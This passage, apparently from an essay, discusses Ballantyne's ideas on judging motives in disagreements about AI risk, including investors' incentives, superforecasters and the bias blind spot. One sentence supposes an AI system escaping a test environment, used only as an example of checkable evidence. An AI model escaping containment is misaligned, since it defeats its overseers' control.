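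The same motive can also push people toward opposite claims. Someone who owns shares in an AI company has a reason to call AI safe, to discourage regulation, and perhaps a reason to call it terrifyingly powerful, to attract investors. Critics have used share ownership to explain both warnings and reassurance. It doesn't explain either one unless a critic can predict which a shareholder will give.

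Training can make one side less likely to be biased by its motives. Ballantyne changes the story of the music contest so that Aksel's father is a professional judge who has learned to avoid favouring his own students. His being the father is then no longer enough reason to discount his opinion. Superforecasters may have a similar advantage, because other people have scored their past predictions. But those scores come mostly from questions about the next few months or years, so superforecasters may not be as good at judging an unprecedented danger over the rest of the century.

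Motives also don't matter when one side has evidence that anyone can check. If a company claims that its system can't escape a test environment and outsiders watch it escape, the claim is false regardless of either side's financial interests.

We find it hardest to judge motives fairly when one of them is our own. Ballantyne describes psychologists' research on the "bias blind spot", the tendency to see much more bias in other people than in ourselves. We judge others by their behavior but ourselves by introspection, which usually doesn't reveal bias. We also tend to assume that we see things as they are, so when well-informed people disagree with us, we conclude that they must be biased. In one experiment with American and Canadian students, those who opposed the US president's decision to invade Iraq saw self-interest as a bigger influence on him than those who supported it did.

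Ballantyne compares this to flying a small plane at high altitude. Lack of oxygen can damage a pilot's reasoning without the pilot feeling any different, so it doesn't help if the fuel calculation still seems right on a second look. The pilot needs an oxygen detector, and a reader judging an explanation of other people's beliefs about AI needs an outside check too. For example, a friend could rewrite the explanation to apply to the other side, with evidence of the same quality, and give each version to different people who don't know which one the reader prefers. If the two groups find the versions about equally convincing, but the reader accepts only the one about their opponents, the difference probably comes from the reader.
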